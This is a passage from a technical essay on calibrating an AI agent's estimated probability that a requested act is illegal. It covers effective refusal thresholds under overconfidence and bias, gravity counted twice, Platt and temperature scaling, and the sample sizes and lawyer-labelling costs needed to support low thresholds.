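When the agent wrongly refuses, *p* is between 0 and *t*, and the expected loss is at most *B*. When it wrongly acts, *p* is above *t*, and the expected loss rises to *H* if the act is certain to be illegal. With *H* = 99*B* and a 1% threshold, wrongly refusing an act that has a 0.5% probability of being illegal loses 0.5*B* in expectation. Wrongly doing an act loses 2*B* if the true probability is 3% and 19*B* if it is 20%.

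Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a general version of this formula for any choice between two actions. In place of *p*, they use the observed frequency among all cases with the same stated probability, which is what a calibration test measures. Their formula gives the loss that better calibration could remove. A further loss comes from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. In the earlier example of a thousand requests all rated at 2%, miscalibration caused no loss, but this second problem caused a loss of 400*B*, because the agent refused 800 requests with a true probability of 0.5% and lost 0.5*B* on each.

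### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A simple way to describe overconfidence uses odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and in general the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the logarithm of the model's odds is always *k* times the logarithm of the true odds:

log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *k* log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose a model gives the true odds raised to the power *k*. It is calibrated if *k* = 1, overconfident if *k* is larger and underconfident if *k* is smaller. With *k* = 2, a true probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%.

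The agent refuses when *q* is above *t*. Setting *q* = *t* and solving for *p* gives the effective threshold, which is the one the agent applies to the true probability. The odds at the intended threshold are *B*/*H*, so the odds at the effective threshold are (*B*/*H*)^(1/*k*). The table gives the results for *k* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, and the largest extra loss the error can cause on a single act.

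| Intended threshold | Effective threshold, *k* = 2 | Largest loss per act | Effective threshold, *k* = 0.5 | Largest loss per act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 25% | 1.5*B* | 1.2% | 0.88*B* |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.1*B* | 0.01% | 0.99*B* |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 30*B* | 0.0001% | 1.0*B* |

Multiplying log-odds by *k* does not affect a 50% threshold, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The distortion grows as the threshold falls below 50%. An agent with *k* = 2 acts as if its probabilities were calibrated but it had replaced the ratio of harm to benefit with its square root, so it treats a harm of 99*B* as about 10*B* and a harm of 999*B* as about 32*B*. An agent with *k* = 0.5 squares the ratio, so it treats a harm of 99*B* as 9,801*B*. A graded rule is therefore least reliable for the most harmful acts, which were the reason for grading it.

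A *k* of 2 is realistic. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts below 10% in Nel's test correspond to *k* = 2.0. The most confident attorneys in the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had a *k* of about 3, which would make a 1% threshold act like an 18% threshold. Both figures are rough, because each comes from a single group of predictions and a directional bias could also explain it.

As *k* grows, every effective threshold moves towards 50%, so the graded rule turns into a fixed one. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example close to this, though not about legality. Qwen3-30B, an open model, estimated the probability that a credit card company would respond to a customer's complaint by paying money. Its log-odds were about eight times too extreme. If that had been its only fault, thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 10% would have acted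 like 29%, 36% and 43%. But it also had a large upward bias: its average forecast was 51%, while only 17% of the complaints led to a payment.

Sudjianto and Burakov then calculated what the model's probabilities would cost a bank that escalated every complaint above a cutoff. An unneeded escalation cost *c* and a missed payment cost 1 − *c*, where *c* was the cutoff. At a 20% cutoff, correcting the scale of the probabilities barely changed the total cost, from 100.2 to 100.7 per thousand complaints. At a 30% cutoff, it reduced the cost from 136.7 to 116.0. This is probably because most of the uncorrected probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so raising the cutoff hardly changed which complaints were escalated. The two uncorrected costs are what we would expect if the bank had escalated the same 530 or so complaints per thousand at both cutoffs, which was reasonable at 20% but not at 30%.

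The total loss from a calibration error also depends on how many requests are close enough to the threshold for the error to change the decision. Among a thousand grave requests with *H* = 99*B* and a 1% threshold, for example, the true probability of illegality might be 0.2% for 900, 4% for 80 and 50% for 20, so about 15 would be illegal.

| Model | Probabilities given to the 900, 80 and 20 | Refused | Loss | ECE | Brier score |
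|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.2%, 4%, 50% | 100 | 265*B* | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Overconfident (*k* = 2) | 0.0004%, 0.17%, 50% | 20 | 505*B* | 0.005 | 0.0100 |
| Underconfident (*k* = 0.5) | 4.3%, 17%, 50% | 1,000 | 985*B* | 0.047 | 0.0127 |
| Constant | 1.5% for all | 1,000 | 985*B* | 0 | 0.0148 |

The overconfident agent wrongly goes ahead with the middle group of 80, which loses an extra 3*B* per act and raises the expected number of illegal acts from about two to five. The underconfident agent wrongly refuses the 900, which loses only 0.8*B* per act, but it does worse overall because it refuses so many. This will often happen when most requests are lawful. A wrong refusal loses at most *B*, so underconfidence is safer for each act, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's total loss.

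### Why a low average error can mislead

Suppose two models each have an expected calibration error of 0.05. The first gives a probability of 60% to acts that are illegal 55% of the time, and the second gives 0.5% to acts that are illegal 5.5% of the time. With a 50% threshold, neither error changes a decision. With a 1% threshold, an agent using the first model still correctly refuses, but an agent using the second goes ahead when it should refuse, for a loss of *B*(5.5 − 1) = 4.5*B* per act. The first model's error changes decisions only at thresholds between 55% and 60%, where the loss is less than 0.1*B* per act.

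The loss formula also implies that a low ECE limits the loss from miscalibration. An error changes a decision only when *t* lies between *p* and *q*, so in those cases the distance from *p* to *t* can't exceed the distance from *p* to *q*. Averaged over all acts, the loss from miscalibration is therefore at most (*B* + *H*) × ECE, which equals *B* × ECE/*t*. This bound requires an ECE computed for the probability of illegality, with a separate group for each value the model gives.

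An ECE of 0.02 would be about as good as the best results in the last two sections. At that ECE, the loss from miscalibration is at most 0.04*B* per act with a 50% threshold and 0.2*B* with a 10% threshold. With a 1% threshold the limit is 2*B*, which is not a useful guarantee because refusing every request loses at most *B* per request. To keep the limit at 0.1*B* with a 1% threshold, the developer would need an ECE of 0.001.

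Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, argue that ECE often greatly overstates the loss from miscalibration. In one example, a forecaster gives 40% to events that happen 20% of the time and 60% to events that happen 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who acts on the forecasts at a 50% threshold loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. Hu and Wu prove that, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss from miscalibration is between ECE² and 2 × ECE.

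Their result depends on the limit on payoffs because, as they point out, multiplying the payoffs by a constant multiplies the loss by the same constant. If we measure losses in units of *B*, the payoffs in a graded rule span 99 or 999 units for the most serious acts, so the loss can be large even when the ECE is small.

In the table of a thousand requests, overconfidence nearly doubles the loss, from 265*B* to 505*B*, but the ECE is only 0.005 and the Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. Both figures are tiny because nearly all the acts are lawful, so any low probability looks accurate on average. Even the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.0148, a tenth of the calibrated model's score in the first section, where 40% of acts were illegal.

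Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, address part of this problem by comparing each model with a constant forecast. On prediction-market questions that closed after the models' training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The models' forecasts therefore contained some information about the individual questions, but not much. This comparison would not reveal the overconfidence of the model in our example, which also beats the constant forecast comfortably.

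Other measures give much more weight to small probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov use one that Alan Turing devised. For each case, they take the odds the model gave against what actually happened, then average these odds over all cases. A calibrated model averages 1. An act that proves illegal after the model put the probability at 0.1% adds 999 to the sum, so this measure reacts strongly to errors that ECE misses. But a few cases can decide the result. In the complaints data, the model with the best decisions averaged 1.70, and 1% of the complaints contributed two thirds of its total. A constant forecast averaged 0.99 and would have passed as calibrated.

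A developer will usually learn more by calculating the loss at each threshold the agent will use, as Sudjianto and Burakov did for the bank. The developer still needs enough illegal acts among those given low probabilities, but this method weights errors by how serious their consequences are.

### Directional bias

Suppose a model's estimated odds of illegality are always a third of the true odds. Thresholds of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% then act like thresholds of 75%, 25%, 2.9% and 0.3%. If the estimated odds are always three times the true odds, the same thresholds act like 25%, 3.6%, 0.34% and 0.03%.

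This bias has the same effect as getting *H* wrong by a factor of three. Unlike overconfidence, it changes the 50% threshold, but it doesn't get much worse as gravity rises. When the odds are a third of what they should be, the extra loss on a single act is 0.5*B* at the 50% threshold and stays below 2*B* at every threshold. With *k* = 2, overconfidence causes an extra loss of 30*B* at a 0.1% threshold.

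A test at one threshold may not distinguish the two problems. At 10%, both the overconfident model and the model with low odds act as if the threshold were 25%. At 0.1%, the overconfident model's effective threshold is 3.1%, ten times that of the model with low odds. A developer who tested the agent only on moderately harmful acts would not know which effective threshold to expect at 0.1%.

Overestimating risk can also do harm. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a study of a heart disease risk score that overestimated risk for patients in British general practice. At treatment thresholds of around 20% and above, using the score was worse than ignoring it. Similarly, an agent that overestimates the probability of illegality could refuse so many lawful requests that its users would be better off with a much cruder rule.

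### Choosing a threshold when the size of the error is unknown

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how the probabilities are wrong. Rothblum and Yona consider a developer who knows only that no group of cases with the same stated probability is off by more than some amount α. The method is to choose the threshold whose worst possible loss, compared with the best threshold in hindsight, is smallest. In terms of refusals, their result for thresholds up to 50% is:

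- If *t* is at least α, keep it.
- If *t* is between α/2 and α, lower it to 2*t* − α.
- If *t* is below α/2, refuse everything.

A developer who intends to use a 1% threshold for a grave act should keep it if the error is at most 1 percentage point, lower it to 0.5% if the error could be 1.5 points, and refuse every such act if it could be 2 points or more. The threshold falls because underestimating the probability of a grave act could do far more harm than overestimating it. If the developer knows only a limit on the average error (ECE), the rule is stricter, and the developer should refuse almost everything as soon as the ECE could exceed the intended threshold *t*.

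A graded rule with a 0.1% threshold would need probabilities accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. None of the legal tests in the previous section had enough questions to show that accuracy.

However, the method is designed for the worst case. A model with errors of 10 points around 50% may have much smaller errors near zero, and lowering the threshold because of the large errors would then be a mistake. Rothblum and Yona saw this when they used data on 2,159 people with brain injuries to predict who would die within six months. Lower thresholds improved decisions when they trained the model on few patients, but with more training data, assuming a large error lost much of the model's benefit.

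Their results also show why one value of α may not fit every case. The model was much less accurate for patients whose oxygen levels had been low, and at some thresholds using it for them was worse than not using it. An agent's probabilities might similarly be good enough for copyright questions but too poor for data protection questions, even if they look fine on average across both.

### Gravity counted twice

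A graded rule already accounts for gravity by lowering *t*. If the model also gives a higher probability of illegality because an act looks harmful, gravity counts twice.

Suppose a statute requires a signed order before a supplier ships any chemical on a list. A customer has signed electronically, and the supplier's agent has to estimate the probability that shipping would be illegal. The legal question is whether an electronic signature satisfies the statute. The answer should be the same for drain cleaner as for a deadly poison, although shipping the poison illegally could do far more harm.

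Suppose the true probability is 0.5% for both, and the threshold for the poison is 1%. The agent should ship it. But if the word "poison" raises the model's estimate to 1.5%, the agent refuses and loses 0.5*B* in expected value. The developer's 1% threshold then acts like one of about 0.34%. If the effect grows with gravity, lower thresholds are distorted more. A model that multiplied the odds by the square root of *H*/*B* would make thresholds of 10%, 1% and 0.1% act like 3.6%, 0.1% and 0.003%.

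An overall calibration test can miss these errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 8% to each of a hundred grave acts, two of which are illegal, and to each of a hundred milder acts, 14 of which are illegal. Since 16 of the 200 acts are illegal, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But with thresholds of 5% for the grave acts and 10% for the milder ones, the agent gets all 200 decisions wrong. It loses an average of 0.6*B* on each grave act by refusing it and 0.4*B* on each milder act by doing it. Testing calibration separately for grave and milder acts would reveal the errors.

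The stated probability can rightly rise with harm, because legislators tend to ban harmful things and some legal standards, such as negligence, depend on how much risk a person took. Harm is counted twice only when the stated probability rises by more than the actual frequency of illegality does.

People seem to make this mistake. *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Beskind, Pearson and colleagues, 2018) found that mock jurors were more confident of guilt when the alleged crime was more serious, whatever the evidence. According to *Severity Of Crime Increases Jurys Belief In Guilt* (Duong, 2018), 600 people rated the strength of cases ranging from illegal distilling to mass murder on a scale from 0 to 100, and the type of crime shifted their ratings by up to 27 points. Pearson told Duong that the effect "goes away with legal training", but according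 to the published abstract, it was much smaller among prosecutors and other lawyers but still rose with the seriousness of the crime.

Skene, another of the researchers, suggested to Duong that people may be thinking about the danger of letting a serious criminal go free. If so, they are letting how harmful an error would be affect their estimate of the probability. A model must keep the two separate for a graded rule to work. The study was about whether a defendant had committed a crime, though, not whether a known act was illegal.

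Experiments on negligence are closer to the second question. In one experiment from Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, participants read about a farmer who houses fruit pickers near a river and decides not to pay for flood protection. Some read that no flood came, and others that a flood killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer was more negligent. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that people consider someone more negligent when the outcome is worse. A 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that hindsight biases judges too.

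An agent deciding whether to act doesn't yet know the outcome, so it can't have quite the same bias, but the lawyers who label past acts to test its probabilities might. If they know that an act ended badly, they may be too ready to call it illegal, and a model that counts gravity twice would then look well calibrated. Developers should hide the outcomes from the lawyers where the law doesn't depend on those outcomes. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, the most effective remedy was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand.

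The evidence on language models is less direct. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested 13 models on whether someone had broken a rule. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers, and the visitors include a blind man with a quiet guide dog and a man with an unruly monkey. The models' judgments depended on the rule's purpose as well as its text, much as people's do. Harm can therefore affect whether a model thinks someone broke a rule. This isn't necessarily an error, because courts also consider a law's purpose.

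More reasoning may not reduce the influence of a rule's purpose. In Nunes and colleagues' tests, most models' judgments didn't change detectably with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave purpose more weight. In contrast, *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* reports that time to reflect brought people's judgments closer to the rule's text.

Other researchers have changed the emotional tone of a question instead of the gravity of the act. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), positive emotions made models judge acts more acceptable and negative emotions less acceptable, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. The effect was weaker in more capable models. These were moral judgments, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used cases closer to legal questions, such as a drunk driving injury and a negligent data breach. Steering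 models towards anger tended to raise their ratings of blame and deserved punishment when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the effect was smaller in some models and reversed in others.

Two experiments in which models acted as judges found the opposite. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A driver had injured a passenger, and the judge had to choose between the laws of Kansas, which limited part of the damages to $250,000, and Nebraska, which had no limit. The researchers varied the law on how to choose, the location of the accident and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 followed the law every time, regardless of who seemed more sympathetic, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also followed it every time. *Judge AI* (2026), by the same researchers, used a war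 crimes case. GPT-4o followed precedent, while judges had tended to favor a sympathetic defendant.

These results suggest that strong models can ignore irrelevant facts when the law is clear. They are weaker evidence about probabilities, because the models only had to pick an outcome. If sympathy or gravity had moved a model's estimated probability of illegality from 0.5% to 1.5%, its answer would have been the same, but an agent with a 1% threshold would have changed its decision. The experiments also varied how sympathetic people were, but not how much harm a wrong decision would do.

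Developers can test for the effect with pairs like the drain cleaner and the poison, where the legal question stays the same and the harm changes. Some difference may be justified if a court would read the statute more strictly for poison, so a panel of lawyers should estimate the probability of illegality for each version. If the model's probabilities differ by more than the panel's, the developer can estimate *H* in a separate call and leave the harm out of the legal question, except where the law depends on it.

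Correcting only this error could make decisions worse, because the error partly offsets overconfidence. Suppose a model has *k* = 2 and triples the odds of illegality for grave acts. If the intended threshold is 1%, its effective threshold is 5.5%. If the developer stops the model from counting gravity twice but doesn't correct the overconfidence, the effective threshold rises to 9.1%.

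## Correcting the probabilities and checking the correction

*Recalibration* means adjusting a model's probabilities with a function fitted to cases whose outcomes are known. The function is simple and takes seconds to fit, but it is hard to find enough acts with known legal status, especially among those to which the model assigns a near-zero probability of illegality.

The procedure has five steps:

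1. Collect acts like those users will request, and have lawyers judge whether each is legal in a given place on a given date. Court rulings can supplement these judgments but not replace them, because litigated acts are a selected sample.
2. Split the acts by date, keeping the newest for testing.
3. Use the older acts to fit a function that turns the model's probability into a corrected one.
4. Test the corrected probabilities near every threshold the agent will use.
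5. Repeat when the law, the model, the prompt or the mix of requests changes.

Developers probably have to check calibration themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The two most common corrections work on the logarithm of the odds, which the previous section used to describe overconfidence. Let *q* be the model's probability of illegality and *r* the corrected one. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a number *T*:

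log[*r*/(1 − *r*)] = (1/*T*) log[*q*/(1 − *q*)].

*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a number *a* and adds a number *b*:

log[*r*/(1 − *r*)] = *a* log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] + *b*.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) describes temperature scaling, introduced in 2017, as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, which dates from 1999. If a model's log-odds are *k* times too extreme, dividing them by a temperature of *T* = *k* corrects them exactly. But temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a directional bias. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant *b* to the log-odds, which multiplies all the odds by e^*b*.

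Suppose a model is overconfident with *k* = 2. If it gives an act a probability of 1.2%, the odds are about 1 to 81. With *T* = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of that, 1 to 9, so the corrected probability is 10%. Now suppose the acts to which the model gives 50% are illegal only a third of the time. Platt scaling with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.69 takes the same square root and then halves the odds to 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%.

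| Model's probability | Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | Platt scaling, *a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 75% | 60% |

Both corrections keep acts in the same order of probability as long as *a* is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and *a* was positive in all of them. Correcting the probabilities therefore has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. In the temperature column, a 1% threshold on the corrected probabilities refuses the same acts as a 0.01% threshold on the originals. A developer with a single fixed threshold could skip the correction and look for a good cutoff, but a graded rule has many thresholds, and one fitted function supplies a cutoff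 for each.

The table also shows a problem for models that write their probabilities as whole percentages. With *T* = 2, a stated 1% becomes 9.1%, so the only answer that could fall below a 1% threshold is 0%. The log-odds of 0% are infinite, so researchers usually replace 0% with a small number before fitting. If that number is 0.5%, the corrected probability is 6.6%, and the agent refuses every grave act. An overconfident model therefore needs to give probabilities much finer than whole percentages for its correction to be useful at low thresholds.

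A developer normally fits *a* and *b* by minimizing the average of −log(*x*), where *x* is the corrected probability of what happened. An illegal act given 10% adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 0.1% adds 6.9, so errors in small probabilities affect the fit. Some researchers instead choose the temperature that minimizes expected calibration error (ECE), as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did with 1,000 separate questions. This is a poor choice for refusal thresholds, because ECE hardly changes when probabilities near zero are wrong.

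Two more flexible corrections are *histogram binning*, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its group, and *isotonic regression*, which fits any set of steps that never goes down. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared both with temperature and Platt scaling and found Platt scaling consistently the best. Both are also dangerous here because, if none of the 50 acts with the lowest probabilities proves illegal, they set the corrected probability for such acts to zero, and the agent will then do them however grave they are. Platt scaling avoids this by assuming that the log-odds follow a straight line. That assumption can also fail near zero, where there are few illegal acts to fit the line to, so the fourth step is necessary.

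### What recalibration has achieved

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models for the probability that each of 675 cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% did. Fezzi fitted Platt scaling on half of the trials and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so the correction to a trial's forecasts never used that trial's outcome.

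| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.219 | 0.024 |

Always answering 75% would have scored 0.185. DeepSeek did worse than that before the correction and clearly better after it. It had answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and the correction replaced those answers with moderate probabilities. But the correction couldn't distinguish between trials that had received the same answer, so most of the corrected forecasts still took only a couple of values.

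Recalibration helped most when one outcome was rare, as illegality usually is. When Fezzi counted as failures only the trials stopped because the treatment wasn't working, 94% of the remaining trials succeeded. A constant forecast scored 0.057, and all four models scored worse, from 0.089 to 0.201. After Platt scaling, the models scored 0.041 to 0.055. Part of this gain came from learning how rare failure was.

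The study also shows why test cases should be newer than the model. Given only a trial's design, Claude Opus 5.5 could name its registry number 69% of the time, so it had evidently read about many of these trials. On 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the four models' discrimination was 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the main set. A correction fitted to cases that a model remembers, such as famous court rulings, will leave its probabilities for new cases overconfident.

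Some of the error is random, and no fitted function can remove it. When Fezzi repeated the question six times for 150 trials, each model's forecasts typically varied by about two percentage points, and about a fifth of DeepSeek's jumped between 0 and 100. A two-point variation may be too much for a 1% threshold, and correcting overconfidence widens it. With *T* = 2, a change from 1% to 3% in the model's answer becomes a change from 9% to 15%. Averaging four runs would roughly halve the variation, if the developer also fits the correction to four-run averages.

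Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested temperature scaling on decision models and ordinary language models. The tasks were business decisions such as whether to pay an invoice, sorting user requests into 150 categories, and four judgments from social science, such as whether an online discussion would end in a personal attack. Each cell gives the ECE before and after scaling:

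| Model | Business decisions | 150 categories | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 → 0.032 | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.251 → 0.038 |
| Kev-9B | 0.087 → 0.047 | 0.377 → 0.046 | 0.138 → 0.029 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.069 → 0.037 | 0.285 → 0.031 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.196 → 0.040 | 0.055 → 0.023 | 0.331 → 0.038 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 0.129 → 0.045 | 0.038 → 0.032 | 0.271 → 0.026 |

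The social science figures understate the error on individual tasks, because they combine tasks on which a model was overconfident with tasks on which it was underconfident. On single tasks, the decision models' errors after scaling ranged from 0.031 to 0.105.

Using a correction that someone else fitted can make calibration worse, as it did for Kev-9B. Its developer had built in a temperature of 2.30, which slightly improved calibration on the business decisions but raised the ECE from 0.051 to 0.377 on the 150 categories. Rafe and Das attribute the increase to fitting the temperature on questions with few options. A temperature fitted to contract questions could fail just as badly on questions about data protection.

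### What recalibration cannot do

Correction doesn't change the order in which a model ranks acts, so a model that ranks them badly will still be bad at separating legal acts from illegal ones. Sudjianto and Burakov prove this for a simplified model that adds up weighted pieces of evidence. If every weight is twice too large, temperature scaling recovers the true probabilities exactly. If the weights are in the wrong proportions, some error remains even after the best possible correction. In one of their simulations, recalibration removed only about a quarter of the avoidable error. A model that gives too much weight to a website's terms of use, and too little to whether the listings are personal data, has its weights in the wrong proportions.

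Their data on credit card complaints show the same thing. The task from the previous section was to predict which complaints would end in a payment. They split 231,521 complaints by year, using 2015 to 2023 for training, 2024 for fitting the corrections and 2025 to 2026 for testing. The costs below are per thousand complaints with a 20% cutoff.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Discrimination | Cost |
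|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the 2024 rate | 0.141 | 0.50 | 135.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.364 | 0.73 | 100.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, recalibrated | 0.137 | 0.73 | 100.7 |
| Regression on words, recalibrated | 0.124 | 0.77 | 90.0 |
| Small language model trained on outcomes | 0.119 | 0.80 | 82.7 |

Recalibration greatly improved Qwen3-30B's Brier score, but the result was only slightly better than that of a constant prediction. A simple regression on the words in the complaint, trained on data from 2018 and earlier, still beat the recalibrated model. If a model is poor at ranking acts by how likely they are to be illegal, a developer will gain more from using a better model, or training one on known outcomes, than from improving the correction.

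Calibration checks can miss this. Like the constant forecast, a small model that ranked complaints no better than chance scored close to the ideal average of 1 on Turing's check (0.95), as did the recalibrated Qwen3-30B (0.96). ECE has the same weakness, as Demir's two copies of Qwen3-8B showed. A test report should therefore include discrimination and the loss at each threshold, alongside the same figures for a constant forecast.

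A correction also depends on the exact question, including its answer options. Sudjianto and Burakov asked Qwen3-30B to choose among a payment, some other remedy and an explanation only. It gave a payment an average probability of 51%. When they merged the other two options into "no monetary relief", the average fell to 31%, although the event was the same. A developer who adds "depends on facts not given" as an answer option to a legal question will need to fit the correction again.

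### Adjusting for the base rate

Test sets often contain about as many illegal acts as legal ones, while nearly all real requests are lawful. A model that is calibrated on such a test will give probabilities that are far too high in use. If the developer knows both base rates, the adjustment is

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate) / (odds at the old base rate).

Suppose half the test acts were illegal and 1% of real requests are. The odds of illegality are 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 99 in use, so the developer divides the odds implied by each stated probability by 99. A stated 50% becomes 1%, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 9 to 99, or about 8%, and a stated 99% becomes 50%. This is Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = −log 99, or about −4.6.

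An agent with a 1% threshold should then refuse whenever the model's unadjusted probability is above 50%. This threshold is easier to check, because a balanced test has many cases around 50% and few around 1%. The adjustment therefore seems to provide small probabilities without the thousands of cases normally needed to check them.

The correction formula assumes that lawful acts in the test look like lawful acts in use, and likewise for illegal ones. Test writers tend to break this assumption by choosing lawful acts that look suspicious. Suppose only one in ten lawful requests in use looks suspicious, and the model always gives the other nine a probability of illegality below 50%. Then lawful acts rated at 50% are ten times rarer in use than the formula assumes. A stated 50% would mean a true probability of about 9% instead of the 1% the formula gives, and the agent would do acts that it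 should refuse.

The base rate is also uncertain. If lawyers examine 300 random requests and find three illegal ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the corrected value of a stated 90% could be anywhere from 2% to 21%. A larger random sample of real requests narrows this range and also shows whether the lawful acts in the test were typical.

### How many cases a small probability needs

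Suppose lawyers examine *n* acts that the model considers safe and find none of them illegal. If the true rate of illegality is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. This is where the earlier figure of 300 cases for a 1% threshold comes from, and supporting 0.1% takes 3,000. Each illegal act in the sample raises the requirement:

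| Illegal acts found | Cases to support 10% | Cases to support 1% | Cases to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 63 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 78 | 775 | 7,750 |

A developer should plan for more cases than the first row lists, because even a good model will often fail the smallest test. If 0.5% of the acts a model classifies as safe are illegal, half the permitted rate, a sample of 300 will include at least one illegal act 78% of the time. With about 1,900 cases, this model would have a four-in-five chance of passing. Testing several thresholds also takes more data, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. With ten thresholds, a cautious developer would want about 530 cases with no illegal acts to support a 1% limit.

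The test's result also depends on which acts the sample contains. In the previous section's example of a thousand grave requests, the overconfident agent went ahead with 900 acts that had a 0.2% chance of being illegal and 80 that had a 4% chance. It should have refused the 80, but only 0.5% of all the acts it did were illegal, so it would probably pass a large enough test of whether the average is below 1%. To find such errors, the developer has to separately test acts with corrected probabilities just below the threshold. This takes a large sample. Even if 10 of 1,000 such acts prove illegal, the true rate is probably anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%.

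Rafe and Das measured how much such guarantees reduce the share of questions a model can answer. They looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of a model's answers would be wrong. When they chose the threshold on separate data without any margin, Jev could answer 93% of the questions with 150 categories, and 4.9% of those answers were wrong. When they also required a statistical test to show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate was at most 5%, Jev could answer only 53% of the questions, and 0.9% of those answers were wrong. On the business decisions, this requirement reduced the share Jev could answer from 17% to 8%, and most other models couldn't meet it at all.

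### What legal labels cost

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, estimate that a test with 250 legal prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, or half an hour to an hour per prompt. At that rate, the 300 acts needed to support a probability of 1% would take 150 to 300 hours and cost $75,000 to $150,000, using the $500 an hour that *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) assumes for legal expertise. The 3,000 acts needed to support 0.1% would take ten times as long and cost $750,000 to $1.5 million. These figures are rough, because the estimate was for narrow subjects such as appeal deadlines, and for checking claims in written answers instead of classifying acts. Lawyers could classify many plainly lawful acts in a minute, but *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of practical legal work, needed about three hours per item.

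Using one model to label acts for another is much cheaper, but it can hide the errors the developer is looking for. Sudjianto and Burakov trained one small model on the regression's probabilities and another on real outcomes. The first had almost the same decision cost as the regression (89.6 compared with 90.0), and the second had a lower cost, 82.7. Checking how closely each model agreed with the regression would not have revealed that improvement. A model could still help choose which acts lawyers examine, as long as they also examine a random sample of the rest.

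The form of the label matters too. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, had three legal experts rate each case from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a very high probability of compliance. These ratings preserve the experts' disagreement, but a 5 could mean either a 3% or a 0.3% chance of illegality. For low thresholds, lawyers need to give numerical probabilities, and a developer can fit Platt scaling directly to those instead of to zeros and ones.

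Labels also apply to only one place. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues note that whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on the city, but eviction rules can differ between counties and change from year to year. A thorough test might have to be repeated for every county, every year. Checking a 1% threshold separately in 50 jurisdictions would take at least 15,000 labels.

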